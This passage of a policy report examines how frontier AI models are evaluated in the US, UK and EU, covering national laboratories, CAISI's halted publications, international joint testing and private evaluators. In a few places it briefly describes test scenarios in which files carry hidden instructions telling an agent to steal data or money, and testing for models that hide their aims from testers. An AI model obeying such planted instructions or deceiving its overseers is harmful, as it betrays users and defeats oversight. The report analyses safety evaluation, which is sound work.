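Another solution is for the developer to employ people with security clearance. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reports that when OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to supply models to the laboratories, it promised that cleared researchers would review some uses and advise on safety. Cleared staff can discuss classified information with a weapons scientist but can't repeat it to uncleared colleagues who build the safeguards, so they would still need something like NNSA's shareable list.

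### What the agreements require

The laboratories' links with evaluators and developers are mostly statements of intent:

| Arrangement | Main purpose | What it requires | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy and Commerce Departments, 2024 | Evaluation and safety research | Nothing legally binding | Each side pays its own costs |
| NNSA and Anthropic, from 2024 | Nuclear evaluation and safeguards | Terms not announced | Not announced |
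| Livermore and Anthropic, 2025 | Everyday use of Claude | Anthropic supplies the service | Livermore, as the customer |
| Energy Department and OpenAI, 2025 | Scientific use of AI | Specific projects need further agreements | Not announced |
| NIST and the Office of Science, 2026 | AI for science and industry | Terms not announced | Not announced |

The Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) gives the department the lead on classified and unclassified nuclear and radiological tests. The department would also run chemical and biological tests. Commerce, through the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), would lead unclassified tests of other national security risks, including cyber-attacks and loss of control. It would also negotiate with companies for both departments' access to models.

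This division is sensible because a developer would deal with one negotiator instead of several agencies. But NNSA started testing Claude four months before the institute signed its agreement with Anthropic, so the laboratories can also get models without CAISI's help.

The memorandum lists what each side "intends" to do and states that it creates no binding obligations. The Energy Department would make its "best effort within existing processes" to give Commerce time on its computers. Neither side transfers money or staff to the other, and all work depends on what each can spare. CAISI therefore gets expert help that it could not afford, but can't insist on having it at a particular time.

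The two departments were late on even their simplest commitment. They intended to announce the agreement within 30 days of signing it, but announced it on 30 October 2024, 69 days after the last signature, dated 22 August.

The agreement runs until August 2029, unless the two departments end it together or one withdraws with 30 days' notice. President Trump's repeal of Biden's AI order did not end it automatically, because the agreement's legal authority comes from older statutes. Elizabeth Kelly, the named coordinator for Commerce, has since left. Neither department appears to have said how much it has used the agreement or published an evaluation under it. The laboratories' other route to CAISI is the TRAINS Taskforce.

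The August 2026 memorandum between NIST and the Energy Department's Office of Science has a different purpose. It is part of the Genesis Mission, a White House programme that aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within ten years by using AI. NIST names biotechnology, quantum science and materials as areas for cooperation. It will contribute two projects, which it runs with the non-profit MITRE:

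- The first project uses AI and robots in manufacturing. It aims to increase drone production tenfold in two years.
- The second develops AI agents that detect and repair cyber-attacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure.

NIST's announcement mentions neither CAISI nor the evaluation of frontier models. The Office of Science is also separate from NNSA, which holds the nuclear secrets. The agreement could still become useful because the two agencies are discussing further areas of work. Arvind Raman, who runs both NIST and CAISI, is well placed to request computing time for model tests.

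The Energy Department signed Genesis memorandums with 24 organisations in December 2025. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists all five developers that have testing agreements with CAISI. Signing a memorandum required little, since some organisations already had projects with the department but others had only answered a public request for information.

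OpenAI's memorandum provides for sharing information and for discussing later agreements. Anthropic hopes to give the department's researchers Claude and a team of engineers for work on energy, biology and scientific productivity. In its announcement, Anthropic mentions the nuclear classifier only as a past project. Neither company promises NNSA early access to a new model in its announcement.

The President's June 2026 memorandum on national security could give the Energy Department more testing to do. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum assigns security work with industry to NSA's centre and also involves the energy secretary. That work may include joint testing. But the Energy Department is not among the agencies listed as responsible for the new classified cyber benchmarks.

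A bill in Congress, the ATOMIC Act, would replace these voluntary arrangements for nuclear risks. The Energy Department would use the laboratories to test advanced models under a seven-year programme. Developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years would have to provide secure access and technical information, according to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*. The programme would also test for deception and ways around safeguards, so it could overlap with CAISI's work.

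### When a laboratory is also a customer

The laboratories use the same companies' models every day. Livermore made Claude available to all its roughly 10,000 staff in July 2025, as Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise* (2025) announced. OpenAI has installed its models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer that researchers from all three nuclear weapons laboratories share.

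A laboratory that already runs a model on its own computer has solved some of the security problems of testing it there. The laboratories also bring together more experts than an evaluator would struggle to assemble alone. At an event that OpenAI and the department held at nine laboratories, more than 1,000 scientists tried models on problems from their own fields and gave structured feedback.

OpenAI wanted the scientists' feedback to improve its future models. A government evaluator would want the same scientists to look for dangers and report to the government first. The scientists may also hesitate to publish a damaging result about a tool their colleagues depend on, especially if the developer's engineers are helping with their research.

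A laboratory that buys Claude is paying Anthropic, so its conflict of interest is milder than that of a tester paid by the developer. But companies and other partners now also support the Energy Department's flagship science programme, the Genesis Mission. The Department of Energy (2026) said in July that members of the Genesis Mission Consortium had committed more than $800 million. A laboratory could reduce the conflict by separating its testers from the staff who buy AI or manage research partnerships, and by having the testers report directly to NNSA or CAISI.

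Political disputes are a more immediate danger. Claude was in use at both Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley when Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in February 2026, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). In a statement that made no exception for safety tests, an NNSA spokesperson told the trade publication Exchange Monitor that the Energy Department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

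A court soon blocked Trump's instruction, but a dispute over buying a model could still interrupt testing of that model at either NNSA or NSA. Separate contracts for using models and for testing them would make it easier to end one without ending the other.

### Other missions, contracts and clearance

Model evaluation is a minor job for the laboratories. NNSA's main duty is the nuclear arsenal, and the White House now wants the laboratories to speed up science with AI. Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to this effort, the Genesis Mission, according to the White House (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). That is 500 times CAISI's annual appropriation, though the $5 billion is not an annual sum. A laboratory director who has to choose between a Genesis project and an urgent model test knows that the White House is paying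 more attention to Genesis.

CAISI could pay laboratories to give its work higher priority, but it has little money for this. Laboratories generally charge other agencies the full cost of a project, including overheads. If a specialist cost $500,000 a year, five would take a quarter of CAISI's appropriation. They would already have clearance, equipment and colleagues to consult, so they might be better value than five beginners hired directly.

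Contracts take time as well. Universities, companies and non-profits run most of the laboratories under contract to the Energy Department, and the 2024 memorandum allows laboratory staff to take part only as those contracts permit and at the direction of the department or NNSA. An outside agency that wants to pay for work usually needs an agreement with the department, approval of the project and a transfer of funds. If these steps take two months, they will finish too late for a model that arrives 30 days before its release. CAISI would have to arrange the staff, computing time and price in advance, then request specific tests as models arrive.

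Security clearance affects what CAISI can do with the results. Under the 2024 memorandum, the Energy Department may brief Commerce staff on secret findings if they have clearance and a need to know. An uncleared CAISI specialist could negotiate access to a model, test it for weeks, and still not be told whether it failed the nuclear test. Even a cleared specialist might be told only the conclusion. CAISI needs at least a few people who can examine the method and the transcripts, or it will have to accept NNSA's conclusions without checking them, as ministers once had to accept the developers'.

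### France's metrology laboratory

France included a national laboratory in its evaluation network, INESIA, from the start. The Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE), one of INESIA's four members, is the national laboratory for measurement and product testing. Since 2008 it has evaluated AI systems, including speech recognition, translation and robots. LNE's testers are part of INESIA and testing is their main job, whereas CAISI has to borrow specialists from American laboratories.

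LNE's skills are closer to NIST's than to Livermore's. It knows how to design a fair comparison and estimate measurement error, but it does not design nuclear weapons. France's expertise in nuclear weapons design is at its atomic energy commission, the CEA, which is not a member of the INESIA network. INESIA would therefore need outside help to judge a model's answer about nuclear weapons, as CAISI does.

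LNE also has a different conflict of interest from Livermore's. It earns part of its income by testing and certifying companies' products, so an AI company could be its customer, and LNE might fear losing business if it is too strict. Livermore is a customer of Anthropic and might fear losing a useful tool. Testing laboratories have long dealt with LNE's problem through accreditation, published methods and rules that separate sales staff from testers. American laboratories could adopt some of these rules for evaluating the models they use.

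## Who decides whether findings are published and acted on?

In the United States, the White House decides in practice whether findings are published and acted on. Its officials told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing assessments of models, and they have made the main decisions about which models to restrict. British ministers have much the same legal control over AISI, but have let it publish results within days of a model's announcement. In the EU, the European Commission decides, and it must defend its decisions in court if a developer sues.

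### From a test to a decision

Suppose a tester at CAISI finds that an unreleased American model can break into well-defended networks. CAISI can tell the developer, which may fix the problem or ignore it. The finding would normally also go to CAISI's director, then to the Commerce Secretary and the White House. Any of them can set it aside because, as Transformer points out, nobody in the federal government is legally required to listen to CAISI. If they want to restrict the model, they need an office with legal powers, such as the export control bureau that banned Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

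CAISI had little part in that decision. Politico's list of seven officials in the early White House discussions, repeated by Transformer, includes the Treasury Secretary, the National Cyber Director and the White House staff secretary, but nobody from CAISI. Later, Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, while Ryan Baasch, an economic adviser, pushed for terms friendlier to industry. CAISI needed someone in this group to argue for its evidence, however good that evidence was.

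In Britain, AISI would take the same finding to the developer, the National Cyber Security Centre and ministers. Ministers could stop AISI from publishing it, since the institute is part of a government department. But no AI law lets them hold back a model's release, so even a finding that the whole government accepts may lead only to a request to the developer. Members of the public can ask for the results under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Act exempts information that comes from GCHQ, however strong the public interest in it.

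In the EU, the AI Act also lets a panel of independent scientists send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model. The Commission may then use its powers, but does not have to. Before the Office tests a model itself, it must consult a board of national governments' representatives. If the Commission then orders a developer to restrict the model, it must give reasons, and the developer can ask the EU's courts to annul the order. The public may see little of the evidence, because the Act protects trade secrets.

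| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can act on a finding | White House and departments with legal powers | Ministers, mostly by persuasion | European Commission |
| Who can stop publication | White House or Commerce Department | Ministers | European Commission |
| Must officials give reasons for restricting a model? | Not publicly, as the June ban showed | No AI law provides for restrictions | Yes, to the developer |
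| What an outsider can do | Request records and sue | Request records and appeal | Request records and sue |

### The halt to CAISI's publications

The first sign that the White House wanted CAISI to say less came in May, when a Commerce Department web page announcing CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI disappeared. The department had announced the agreements on 5 May. The page was gone by the afternoon of 11 May, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026), and its address later led to CAISI's website. Neither the department nor the White House immediately responded to questions.

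In June, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, offered a partial explanation. Unnamed sources said White House officials had told CAISI to remove the announcement while the officials completed Executive Order 14409.

The same story revealed that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while agencies put the order into effect. CAISI could still test models and work with other agencies. Some officials saw the instruction as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over evaluation. They were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group the work that CAISI already did. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said the whole administration was working closely together, but she neither confirmed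 nor denied the instruction.

Transformer and the Associated Press later reported the halt as fact, but CAISI still published its report on GLM-5.2 and its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI after the instruction. Both concern Chinese open-weight models, so officials may have made an exception for foreign models or approved these two individually. CAISI does not appear to have published a similar report on a new American model since June. A reader who relied on its reports could wrongly conclude that only Chinese models have problems worth reporting.

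In August, Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The article names no member of Congress and mentions no answer. An agency can ignore a letter from one member with little risk, but a committee can summon officials and demand documents, and Congress as a whole can attach conditions to CAISI's funding.

### The Super Intelligence Force

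On Sunday 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" that would coordinate federal AI policy. The other three leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and Wiles, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). None of the four comes from CAISI or the Commerce Department.

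Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, which bases its description of the group's charter on press reports. Former Trump AI adviser David Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government. The Force first met in the last week of October, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

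The Force has 120 days to give Trump a report on AI risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation. Even if the period began on 4 October, the report would not be due until 1 February 2027. The charter also raises the question of whether developers should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. Such a duty could greatly help evaluators, who now depend on developers to volunteer this information. But the Force can only recommend it, and Congress would probably have to pass a law. A later president could abolish the Force as easily as Trump created it, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised the initiative for lacking a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

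On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met companies that had signed the White House Accord, a voluntary pact on internal controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the two sides repeated a government assessment about cryptography, which concluded that AI companies' recent discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The assessment may well be right, but CNA's account does not name the agency that made it or give the evidence for it, and a bank deciding whether to replace its encryption needs to know both.

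### The withheld framework

The White House has been even more secretive about the voluntary scheme for testing covered frontier models before release. Executive Order 14409 classifies the benchmarks and the threshold but not the scheme itself, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes. The public could not read the rules, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed a draft and sent joint comments, asking to keep running A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product, during development without government interference. The White House agreed, according to Politico reporting cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

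On 1 September the non-profit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies to obtain the scheme's text, the names of its participants and its legal basis. Writing for the group, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers can use them, with no outside oversight. A White House spokesperson replied that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

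On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which come to 60 pages. It did so despite an agreement with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a small website about AI incidents and lawsuits, summarises the government's list:

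- the framework, seven pages long and dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order from May, which the government cites as the record of its legal authority
- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, that name trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release.

The messages begin on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were approving customers before they had finished writing the rules. The government says it took the partners' names from the companies' confidential customer lists. This suggests that developers propose partners and officials approve them, which gives existing customers a considerable advantage.

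For the framework, the government relied partly on an exemption that covers only classified information. It now appears to be treating the framework as classified, although the order did not classify it. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether this is justified.

### The argument for secrecy

The argument for keeping findings secret is that publishing them helps attackers, that publicity discourages developers from sharing their models, and that a fast response requires central control. AISI's practice of publishing results provides some evidence on each claim.

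Whether published results help attackers depends on how much detail they contain. AISI published Mythos Preview's scores along with advice on protecting networks. An attacker learns from such a score that the model is worth trying, but not how to carry out a particular attack, and developers advertise similar scores themselves. Open-weight models are a harder case, because criminals can use a good score to choose which free model to download. AISI and CAISI published their results for Kimi K3 before Moonshot had released the weights, which gave defenders some warning. Test questions, working attack code and methods of getting around safeguards are much more likely to help attackers, but an evaluator can withhold these and still publish the score.

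The fear that developers will stop cooperating is reasonable, since one bad report could drive away a company's customers. Yet Microsoft announced its agreement with AISI in May, the month after the Mythos results came out, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published vulnerabilities that AISI found in their models. OpenAI also talked to officials in Washington about the importance of preserving CAISI's power, according to the Hindustan Times story. These cases show that developers will tolerate some publicity, but not whether they would tolerate full disclosure, because outsiders can't see what AISI agreed to leave out or how long it waited for developers to fix a fault.

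Central control can make a government faster. It let the Commerce Department ban Fable 5 within days, but the same White House was slow to agree on a policy for Mythos Preview. Having one person in charge doesn't require secrecy, because an official can make an urgent decision alone and publish the reasons a week later.

Semafor's opinion article *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* gives a different reason for secrecy. Its author thinks the real use of the scheme is to give the US government a head start in understanding new models, which could help it both attack and defend networks. That is a plausible reason to hide some results from other countries, but secrecy would also keep them from American hospitals and power companies, which then couldn't act on them. The author concedes that a wholly secret process does not inspire confidence, and points out that the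 government doesn't approve medicines or test cars that way. He thinks there is little to hide yet, because the science is so immature. If he is right, it is more important to let outsiders critique the tests than to keep them secret.

### The argument for publication

Publication helps people find mistakes. Because CAISI published DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on each benchmark, anyone could examine why CAISI and DeepSeek disagreed about how far the model lagged. CAISI also disclosed the limits of its biology test, so readers know not to treat a high score as proof of dangerous knowledge. A minister who gets only a one-page secret summary may not learn the reason for the disagreement or the limits of the test.

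Published evidence also lets people challenge a decision. When the government banned Fable 5, it did not publish its reason. If officials had published a short statement of what they feared, other researchers could have checked within days whether weaker models posed the same danger. Universities, banks and other customers who suddenly lost the model could also have judged how long the ban was likely to last.

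Other countries benefit as well. Few governments can afford an institute like AISI, but any government can read its estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyber skills. A small country can use that estimate to plan its defences without testing models itself.

The benefits of publishing findings are limited. Outsiders can't check a score properly without the transcripts, which may contain attack methods or a developer's secrets. Evaluators also have to keep their questions private so that developers can't train on them. Testers who know the public will read their report may write more cautiously than in a private memo. Publication also doesn't make anybody act, as the slow American response to AISI's Mythos results showed.

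### Publishing the threshold

A government can publish its rules and still keep its tests secret. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes that officials publish the threshold at which a model needs review but keep the test methods classified. Export controls have worked this way for decades. American rules, for example, use a key length of 56 bits to help decide which encryption products need closer control, and a company can check its key length without knowing how the government breaks codes.

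AI capability is harder to measure than the length of a key. Scores depend on the computing budget, so two honest laboratories could disagree about whether a model meets the threshold. A usable rule would have to specify much of the test method, including the budget, the tools and the number of attempts.

De Mooy proposes using a simple public measure as a screen and reserving the classified benchmarks for the models it flags. One candidate is training compute, which a developer knows before training starts. The EU already uses this measure, and an earlier American threshold was ten times the EU's. De Mooy warns that compute is a poor definition of risk, since developers can make a model more capable after training with little extra computing. She would add tests of dangerous abilities, checks on later changes to the model, and the power to update the criteria.

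A public screen would also weaken the objection that developers could train a model to stay just below a published threshold, because the most important threshold would remain secret and officials could set the public one low. A low screen would require more testing, however. If 20 models a year passed the screen and only eight proved dangerous enough to be covered, one team would spend 24 weeks testing the other 12, at two weeks each. Staff shortages may therefore limit how low officials can set the screen.

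De Mooy also wants annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided. These would cost almost nothing to produce and would not help attackers. Unlike even a detailed account of a single test, they would show whether reviews usually end on time and whether officials treat competitors alike.

### Does closeness to politicians help?

In November the Associated Press reported that White House officials had asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office, which it did not identify. It cited two former government officials who did not want to be named because they feared repercussions for current staff. The AP report may concern the three senior officials who, according to The Information, were to move to the White House and work for Cairncross and Kratsios.

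Supporters of the move told the Associated Press that it could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June support their case, because CAISI tested the model but was not included in the discussions. A tester who works near the National Cyber Director has a better chance of correcting a mistake before it becomes an order.

Critics worry that officials will change or bury findings to please the technology industry. The chain of command is another reason for concern. Cairncross was one of the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing, and staff who work for him will find it hard to argue that the reports should resume. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy institute, objected more broadly that the administration was overshadowing risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights by treating model safety as a matter of national security.

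However, CAISI was not independent of the White House even when it was still inside the Commerce Department. The White House removed its director after four days and halted its publications. The centre also had little influence. Moving closer to the White House may give it some influence and reduce its independence less than critics fear, but it would also lose what remains of its reputation as a neutral technical body. Developers might then share less with it, and foreign governments might trust its reports on Chinese models less.

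AISI's first chair reported directly to the Prime Minister, and Jade Leung was the Prime Minister's AI adviser while also serving as the institute's chief technology officer. She could take a serious finding to the Prime Minister the same day, but she was also advising a Prime Minister who wanted AI investment, which might tempt anyone to soften bad news. There is no public evidence that she or any minister changed a finding, though such a change would be hard for outsiders to detect.

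The British arrangement has two advantages over the American one, though both depend on ministers' goodwill. The government announces these appointments, so people know who advises whom, while CAISI's new reporting line is informal and came to light through anonymous sources. AISI has also continued to publish, which lets outsiders compare some of its findings with what ministers do.

Britain already protects official statistics from the same kind of pressure. Senior statisticians decide what to publish and when. Ministers who get early access usually see the figures no more than 24 hours before release, and they can't delay or rewrite them. No law gives the head of AISI or CAISI the same right to control publication.

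## How much of the work can allies and private evaluators do?

Allies can share test methods, software and results for models that anyone can download. Private evaluators can check much of what developers claim about their safeguards. But most private evaluators can't use classified information, and both groups usually need a developer's consent to test an unreleased model. Private evaluators also need to be checked, which could add to CAISI's work.

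### The American and British agreement

In April 2024 the US and UK governments signed a memorandum of understanding on testing AI. Their institutes would develop common methods, exchange information about models' abilities and risks, consider lending each other staff, and test at least one publicly available model together. In late 2024 the institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Both institutes later tested Anthropic's classifiers by attacking them, and in 2026 they assessed Kimi K3 together within a week of its release.

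The partnership works partly because each institute has its own agreements with developers, so neither has to pass an unreleased model to the other. The institutes can save time by dividing the tests, with one covering cyber-attacks and the other biology. If both run the same test, they save no time but may catch each other's mistakes.

CAISI probably gains more from the arrangement, since AISI is much larger and has built cyber ranges that CAISI would struggle to afford. But an American official who wants to restrict an American model may be reluctant to rely on a foreign government's evidence.

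### The international network

The United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The network's members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Delegates pledged $11 million for research on preventing fraud and non-consensual deepfakes, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reported that the network changed its name in late 2025 after a meeting in San Diego, and that Britain became its coordinator.

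Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have published three joint testing exercises. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the first, a "proof of concept" led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. They tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. According to a summary by Korea AISI, they learned they needed to align their methods.

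The second exercise, in early 2025, tested whether safeguards hold in different languages and whether a language model can mark answers as well as a person. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports on it. Korea AISI lists ten languages in its summary and notes that marking was subjective and translation imperfect.

### The 2025 exercise on AI agents

Nine members took part in the third and largest exercise, which they published in July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) notes that the United States was not among them, although the British-led part of the exercise used test software that CAISI had written.

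Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of task. In the first, a user asks an agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In the second, the user's request is harmless, but a file the agent opens contains a hidden instruction to steal data or money. In the third, the agent could cause harm through carelessness, for example by posting a batch of tweets without noticing that one contains a password.

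UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives a total of about 1,500 tasks, counting each translation separately. The full report lists 158 distinct tasks, which the institutes used in nine languages. The organisers took most of them from public benchmarks, and Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud. Singapore ran the tasks on two agents, two other models judged the results, and people who knew each language checked the judgements.

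Splitting the marking by language is a sensible way to share work. Two agents each doing 158 tasks produce 316 transcripts per language. At ten minutes a transcript, one language takes about 53 hours to mark, and all nine would take one institute about 470 hours. Few institutes employ people who can read Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili.

The agents did poorly. The best pass rate in any language was about 57% for one agent and 35% for the other, whereas the best rates in the earlier exercise, which tested conversation, reached about 99%. But the two exercises used different models and tasks, and an agent could fail without doing anything dangerous, either by refusing a harmless request or by being unable to use the tools.

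One automated judge disagreed with the human markers about 23% of the time, and the other about 28%. In most languages the judges were too lenient. If all of the first judge's errors were lenient, an agent that really passed 40% of tasks would appear to pass 63%. According to Adan and colleagues, the judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so institutes that lack speakers of these languages have the most reason to ask for help.

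Britain led the other part of the exercise, on cyber-attacks. AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models on 119 capture-the-flag tasks from two benchmarks, with ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Doubling the limit produced almost no extra successes. This does not contradict AISI's 2026 warning about tests with low token limits, because the models in the exercise were much weaker and could not make good use of more tokens. The models also ran into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may understate their skill.

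The exercise was not mainly a comparison of the three teams. They first ran the same baseline test to check that their setups matched, then each changed different settings, such as the tools or the randomness of the model's answers. But the results do show how much two teams could disagree by luck. On the easier benchmark, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks on some attempts but not on others. Suppose two teams use identical settings and try each task once. If each of those 45 tasks has a 50% chance of success, the typical (standard deviation) gap between their scores is:

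√(2 × 45 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 79 ≈ 6 percentage points

The gap would then be less than about 12 points in 95% of cases. With ten attempts at each task, it would be less than 4 points. Differences in method add further variation, and AISI says the earlier exercises showed that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". A government should therefore be wary of treating a few points' difference between two institutes' scores as a real difference between models.

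Adan and colleagues found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models, while Canada and Kenya have no documented runs in any of the three. Kenya wrote tasks, translated them and analysed results, but the records don't show that it could repeat the test by itself. Canada's similar role suggests that national income doesn't fully explain who ran the models, and either country may have chosen its role. Still, an institute can take part in every exercise without gaining the ability to test a model in a crisis.

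Joint exercises are also slow. Korea AISI's outline scheduled the third for April to July 2025, which is too long for a model that evaluators receive a month before release. Adan and colleagues found no later exercise by the whole network. Smaller groups may be more practical. Singapore and South Korea followed up with their own test of how agents leak data during 12 routine tasks, such as taking on a new employee (*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, 2026).

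### What allies can't share

Classified results are the hardest to share. The United States, Britain, Canada and Australia belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and a 1958 treaty lets the first two exchange information on nuclear weapons. The network's other six members have narrower arrangements, so the full network can't work together on the most sensitive questions. Some unclassified material is also too risky to share. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from the Canadian institute that evaluators should explain their methods openly but withhold weapons and cyber datasets and details of jailbreaks.

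Unreleased models are difficult to test jointly because a developer that trusts CAISI with a model has not agreed to give it to nine other members, any of which could leak it. The joint exercises have therefore relied mostly on open-weight models. The US government can also stop an ally from testing an American model even if the developer is willing. The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied to all foreign nationals, which on its terms would include AISI's staff.

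Sharing also becomes harder when one partner stops publishing. CAISI can still brief AISI privately about American models, but AISI may be unable to pass on what it learns, and smaller members lose the public CAISI reports they relied on. Allies can't tell whether CAISI is silent about a model because it found nothing or because the White House told it not to publish. AISI can test the model itself, but most other members can't.

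### Private evaluators

METR and Apollo Research are among the best known private evaluators. METR, a California non-profit formerly called ARC Evals, measures how long and difficult a task an AI agent can complete. Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, specialises in testing for deception, such as whether a model hides its aims from the people testing it.

METR relies mainly on donations and does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, although they have given it free model access and credits. Apollo began with charitable grants and also offers services to developers. Adan and colleagues treat grants as money the evaluator controls, but credits as only partly under its control because the provider can withdraw them.

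Access depends on the developer too. An evaluator may only be able to send a model questions, or it may also see the model's private reasoning and ask the developer's engineers for information. Deeper access can require the evaluator to get the developer's approval before publishing. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. A developer can also decline to provide its next model without giving a reason.

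In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Adan and colleagues summarise them as enough technical access, computing power and time, and the freedom to choose methods and present results. An evaluator can insist on these conditions only if it is willing to refuse a test that doesn't meet them, and refusing would leave the public knowing even less about the model.

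| | Government evaluator | Evaluator with donor funding | Auditor hired by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Taxpayers | Donors | The developer |
| Who can refuse access to an unreleased model? | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Can it use secret knowledge? | Yes, with cleared staff | Rarely | Rarely |
| Who can hold back findings? | Its government | The developer, if the agreement allows | The developer, if the contract allows |

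Government testers can brief ministers on what an enemy could do with a model. Private evaluators are not bound by civil service pay limits, can publish without a minister's permission, and can investigate a company the government favours without worrying about trade policy. FFRDCs, the non-profit centres that work for federal agencies, fall between the two because their staff have security clearances but the centres depend on their sponsors.

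In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding third-party evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could watch a model develop, instead of receiving it shortly before release, and could examine models that the company uses internally but never sells. American bank regulators already keep examiners inside the largest banks, but the government chooses those examiners and gives them legal powers. Embedded evaluators without such protection depend on the company's continued goodwill.

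### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a single page and not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Companies that train or deploy frontier models are to have four layers of control:

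1. Internal controls to monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and to stop them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to make its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board to oversee the controls and receive reports from the internal team and the auditor.

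Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but did not sign. The accord therefore covers a different group of companies from CAISI's testing agreements, which include Microsoft but not Nvidia.

The accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Auditors are to assess whether controls operate "as intended", and the companies decide what the controls are intended to do. A weak filter could pass the audit if it blocked everything its designers meant it to block. Under the four layers, auditors also report to the board committee, not to CAISI or the public.

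A board committee could still be useful, because directors can demand answers from engineers, delay a release and see commercial secrets that no evaluator would get. But they are responsible for the company's interests, and few have tested a model. They may also not be independent of the chief executive. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls most of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who obstruct him.

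On 3 December the administration and the companies agreed on deadlines, CNA reported. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for these controls, and they will "aim" for their board committees to have met. Auditors may start work a month before the minimum standards exist. They could help write the standards, but they would then be auditing companies against standards they had helped write.

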